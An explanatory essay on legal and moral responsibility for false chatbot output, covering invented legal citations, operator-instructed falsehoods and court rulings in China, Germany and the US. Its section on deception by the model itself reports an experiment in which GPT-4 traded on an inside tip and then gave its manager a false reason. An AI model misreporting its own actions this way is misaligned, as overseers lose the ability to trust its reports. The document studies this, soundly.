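A lawyer asks a chatbot for cases that support an argument, and some of the cases it supplies don't exist. If the lawyer files them without looking them up, nobody has intended to mislead the court, but the lawyer is still at fault. *AI in the Trenches and on the Bench* (Currier, 2026) quotes an American Bar Association article saying that the duty of competence requires lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use. A lawyer who knows the cases are false and files them anyway is deceiving the court. The chatbot's error has the same cause in both situations,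 and any intent to deceive arises only when the lawyer files the cases.

A lawyer can also be misled by an invented answer at first and later misuse it deliberately. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. He found bad faith, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned whether they existed. The lawyers could have prevented the original mistake by looking the cases up, but their later conduct called for a penalty.

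A company's position also changes once it learns that its bot is unreliable. Suppose the shop finds out in March that its bot invents return periods, and leaves it running until June. The false answers before March were mistakes. From then on, the company knows that some customers will get false answers, though not which customers or what the answers will be. Accepting that risk is reckless, but it isn't the same as wanting customers to be misled. The company does intend to mislead them if it keeps the bot because the inventions save it money, for example by persuading customers that they have missed a deadline.

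An operator can also put a falsehood in the bot's instructions. If a shop tells its bot to say that customers have 14 days to return items, knowing that its policy allows 30, the company is lying through the bot. Checking the bot's replies against its instructions would reveal no error, and a model that followed instructions better would repeat the false rule more reliably. The customer sees the same kind of sentence as in an invented answer, so an investigator would need the system prompt to tell the two apart.

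### Deception by the model itself

A model could in principle deceive someone without any person intending it to. This is strategic deception, which requires the model to represent the truth and to state something false in order to make someone believe it. The kettle bot doesn't represent the truth, so it isn't deceiving anyone in this sense.

In a 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio. Its manager had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable, but when the model received an inside tip, it often traded on it and then gave the manager a different reason for the trade. The model had the tip in its input, so its false report can't be explained by a missing fact.

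The researchers designed the scenario to put the model under pressure, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. It is also open to dispute whether the model had an aim in the full sense. But the remedy clearly differs from the one for invention, because the trading model already had the facts and misreported them, while the kettle bot lacked a fact that the manual would provide. A better test for the trading model is to change what it stands to gain from a false report and see whether the report changes.

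### A promise that no person made

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for false statements that nobody intended. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, discusses four cases from China, Germany and the United States. It concludes that courts are increasingly holding AI providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucinations. One of the Chinese cases ended in the provider's favor.

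In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. It gave him wrong information about a campus, and when he objected, it repeated that the campus existed. It then added, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (translation from City News Service's *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000. Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). After Liang supplied details from the university's website, the chatbot admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

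Nobody at the company had decided to make the promise, but it was plausible in the same way as the five-second reset. People who offer money if they turn out to be wrong are usually sure of themselves, so the offer naturally follows a confident denial.

The court dismissed the claim. Song and Wu report its reasoning in a Chinese legal newspaper (*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, 2026, "China's first lawsuit over a generative AI 'hallucination'"). The court gave four reasons why the promise didn't bind the developer:

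- An AI system has no legal personality, so it can't act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company hadn't used the model as a tool to set or convey such a promise.
- Social attitudes and business practice didn't yet give Liang good grounds to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had told anyone it would be bound by what the model generated.

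The last two reasons depend on the circumstances. Liang asked a general chatbot about a university, and the offer of 100,000 yuan was extraordinary. A shop that puts a bot on its own support page, as Air Canada did, invites customers to rely on the bot's answers about refunds. The Hangzhou ruling is therefore a poor defense for a shop whose bot promises an ordinary refund.

Liang also argued that the false information itself had harmed him. The court applied ordinary liability, under which the claimant must show fault, rather than strict product liability, under which a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. It reasoned that a chatbot is a service with no fixed purpose or workable quality standard, and that its developer can't adequately foresee or control each answer. It also thought that strict liability might hold back the industry.

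It then set out the developer's duties of care, which are to strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's normal methods to improve accuracy. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comments appear with the newspaper report, describes the first duty as one of result and the duty of accuracy as one of means. A developer therefore breaches the first duty whenever prohibited content appears, but it can meet the duty of accuracy even if its chatbot gives false answers.

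This developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and it used retrieval. The court found no fault. Liang also had no evidence for his claim that he had missed a chance to apply, and the court saw no causal link between the false information and his decisions.

Under this approach, the user bears any loss if the developer took the usual care. That standard may rise as the industry's methods improve, and the court expected more from services in fields such as health care and counseling. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) points out that the case doesn't settle what happens when an invented answer causes serious harm. The judgment was still not public in February 2026, so these details come from the court's announcement and reports.

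Other Chinese rulings show that requiring fault doesn't always protect the provider. According to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026), the Nanjing court held a provider responsible for false information that harmed someone's reputation, without imposing strict liability. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes what may be the same dispute, in which a court ordered an apology after Baidu's AI falsely claimed that a lawyer had a criminal conviction.

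### German courts and a company's own statements

The German company Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments, and its directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The bot replied that they were and offered to book an appointment. When asked again about their titles, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and then in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had any specialist qualification, and the last two titles don't exist.

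The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify and later published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. Aesthetify argued that the bot worked autonomously, without any human deciding its answers, and drew only on the company's own web pages and questions and answers, which contained no false claims about the directors. The website advertised specialist titles held by other doctors at the clinic, which may have made the false answer more likely, though the judgment doesn't establish the cause.

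The court accepted that nobody had decided on the individual answers, but it held Aesthetify responsible for them because the company had chosen to use the bot and could control it. After the association complained, Aesthetify had switched the bot off, then added an instruction and a word filter that stopped the false claims. The judges took how easily it did this as proof of control. They compared the bot to a contract-writing program whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already attributed to the company behind it.

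Aesthetify also argued that it couldn't have foreseen the answers. The court replied that this would matter only if the company were answering for a third party's wrongdoing, and the chatbot was not a third party. It added that patients were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the ruling consistent with the Air Canada decision and sees signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like fixed text on a website. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm ruling was not yet final in June 2026 and the company could appeal.

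The questions to Aesthetify's bot were neutral, so the judges did not decide whether a company is responsible for statements that a user provokes with slanted questions. An exception would make sense for users like the one in the one-dollar car incident, but it should not cover every leading question, because customers who don't know the facts often ask honest questions that contain false assumptions.

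A court in Munich reached a similar result about Google two weeks later. When someone typed a publisher's name into the search box, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, then answered "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It also tied the publisher to companies that none of the linked pages connected with it, according to the judgment, LG München I (2026).

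Vetrugno (2026) explains in *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* that German law has long treated search engines as indirectly responsible for what they display, which in practice meant they had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. A Munich court held Google directly responsible because its AI overview rearranged and reworded the source material and contained new judgments and claims missing from the sources. Otherwise, the publisher in the case might have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked websites had never made those claims.

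Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The court answered that whoever makes a statement isn't excused because users can disprove it, and that an overview would be of little use if people had to read all its sources anyway.

The publisher complained on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text. Google said that machine learning had since changed the summary, but the court noted that Google hadn't compared the overview with its sources even after the complaints. Google was in the same position as the shop that leaves its bot running after March. Its failure to check doesn't prove that it wanted to harm the publisher, and the court didn't need such a finding to grant an interim order against most of the claims.

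German law on this point is unsettled. Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, apparently from Google, announcing an appeal. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) notes that a Berlin court ruled on AI search answers days later. SKW Schwarz, another law firm, finds that two recent German decisions take different approaches.

### An invented accusation in Georgia

In the American case that Cai discusses, *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the chatbot falsely claimed that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial. Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and had soon established that the claim was false, so the court held that a reader in his position couldn't have taken it as fact.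 The court also found that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any loss.

Other American claimants have alleged wider harm. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) describes a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, over an AI platform's false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company claims that customers left after seeing the statement. The activist Robby Starbuck sued over a chatbot's statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and settled four months later, which left legal responsibility undecided.

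| Case | What the claimant wanted | Fault required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Hangzhou | Money | Yes | Dismissed |
| Walters, Georgia | Money | Yes | Judgment for OpenAI |
| Aesthetify, Hamm | An order to stop, plus €260 in costs | No | Granted, but not final in June 2026 |
| Publisher against Google, Munich | An order to stop | No | Mostly granted as an interim order |

The results differ partly because the claimants sought different remedies. A court can order a company to stop making a false statement without deciding whether anyone was careless, but Liang and Walters had to prove both fault and a loss. Cai's conclusion about growing responsibility fits the German rulings better than it fits these two cases.

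The courts also gave different weight to warnings. Notices that answers might be wrong helped the developers in Hangzhou and Georgia. The Hamm judges rejected the idea that customers generally distrust chatbots, and remarked that Aesthetify would hardly have installed one if customers did. The Munich judges found no notice in the overview itself that its content might be unreliable.

A customer who discovers in time that the 60-day refund rule is false has lost nothing, so she would probably get no money under the approach taken in Hangzhou or Georgia. In Germany, a consumer association could still seek an order against the shop if the false rule was likely to influence what people buy.
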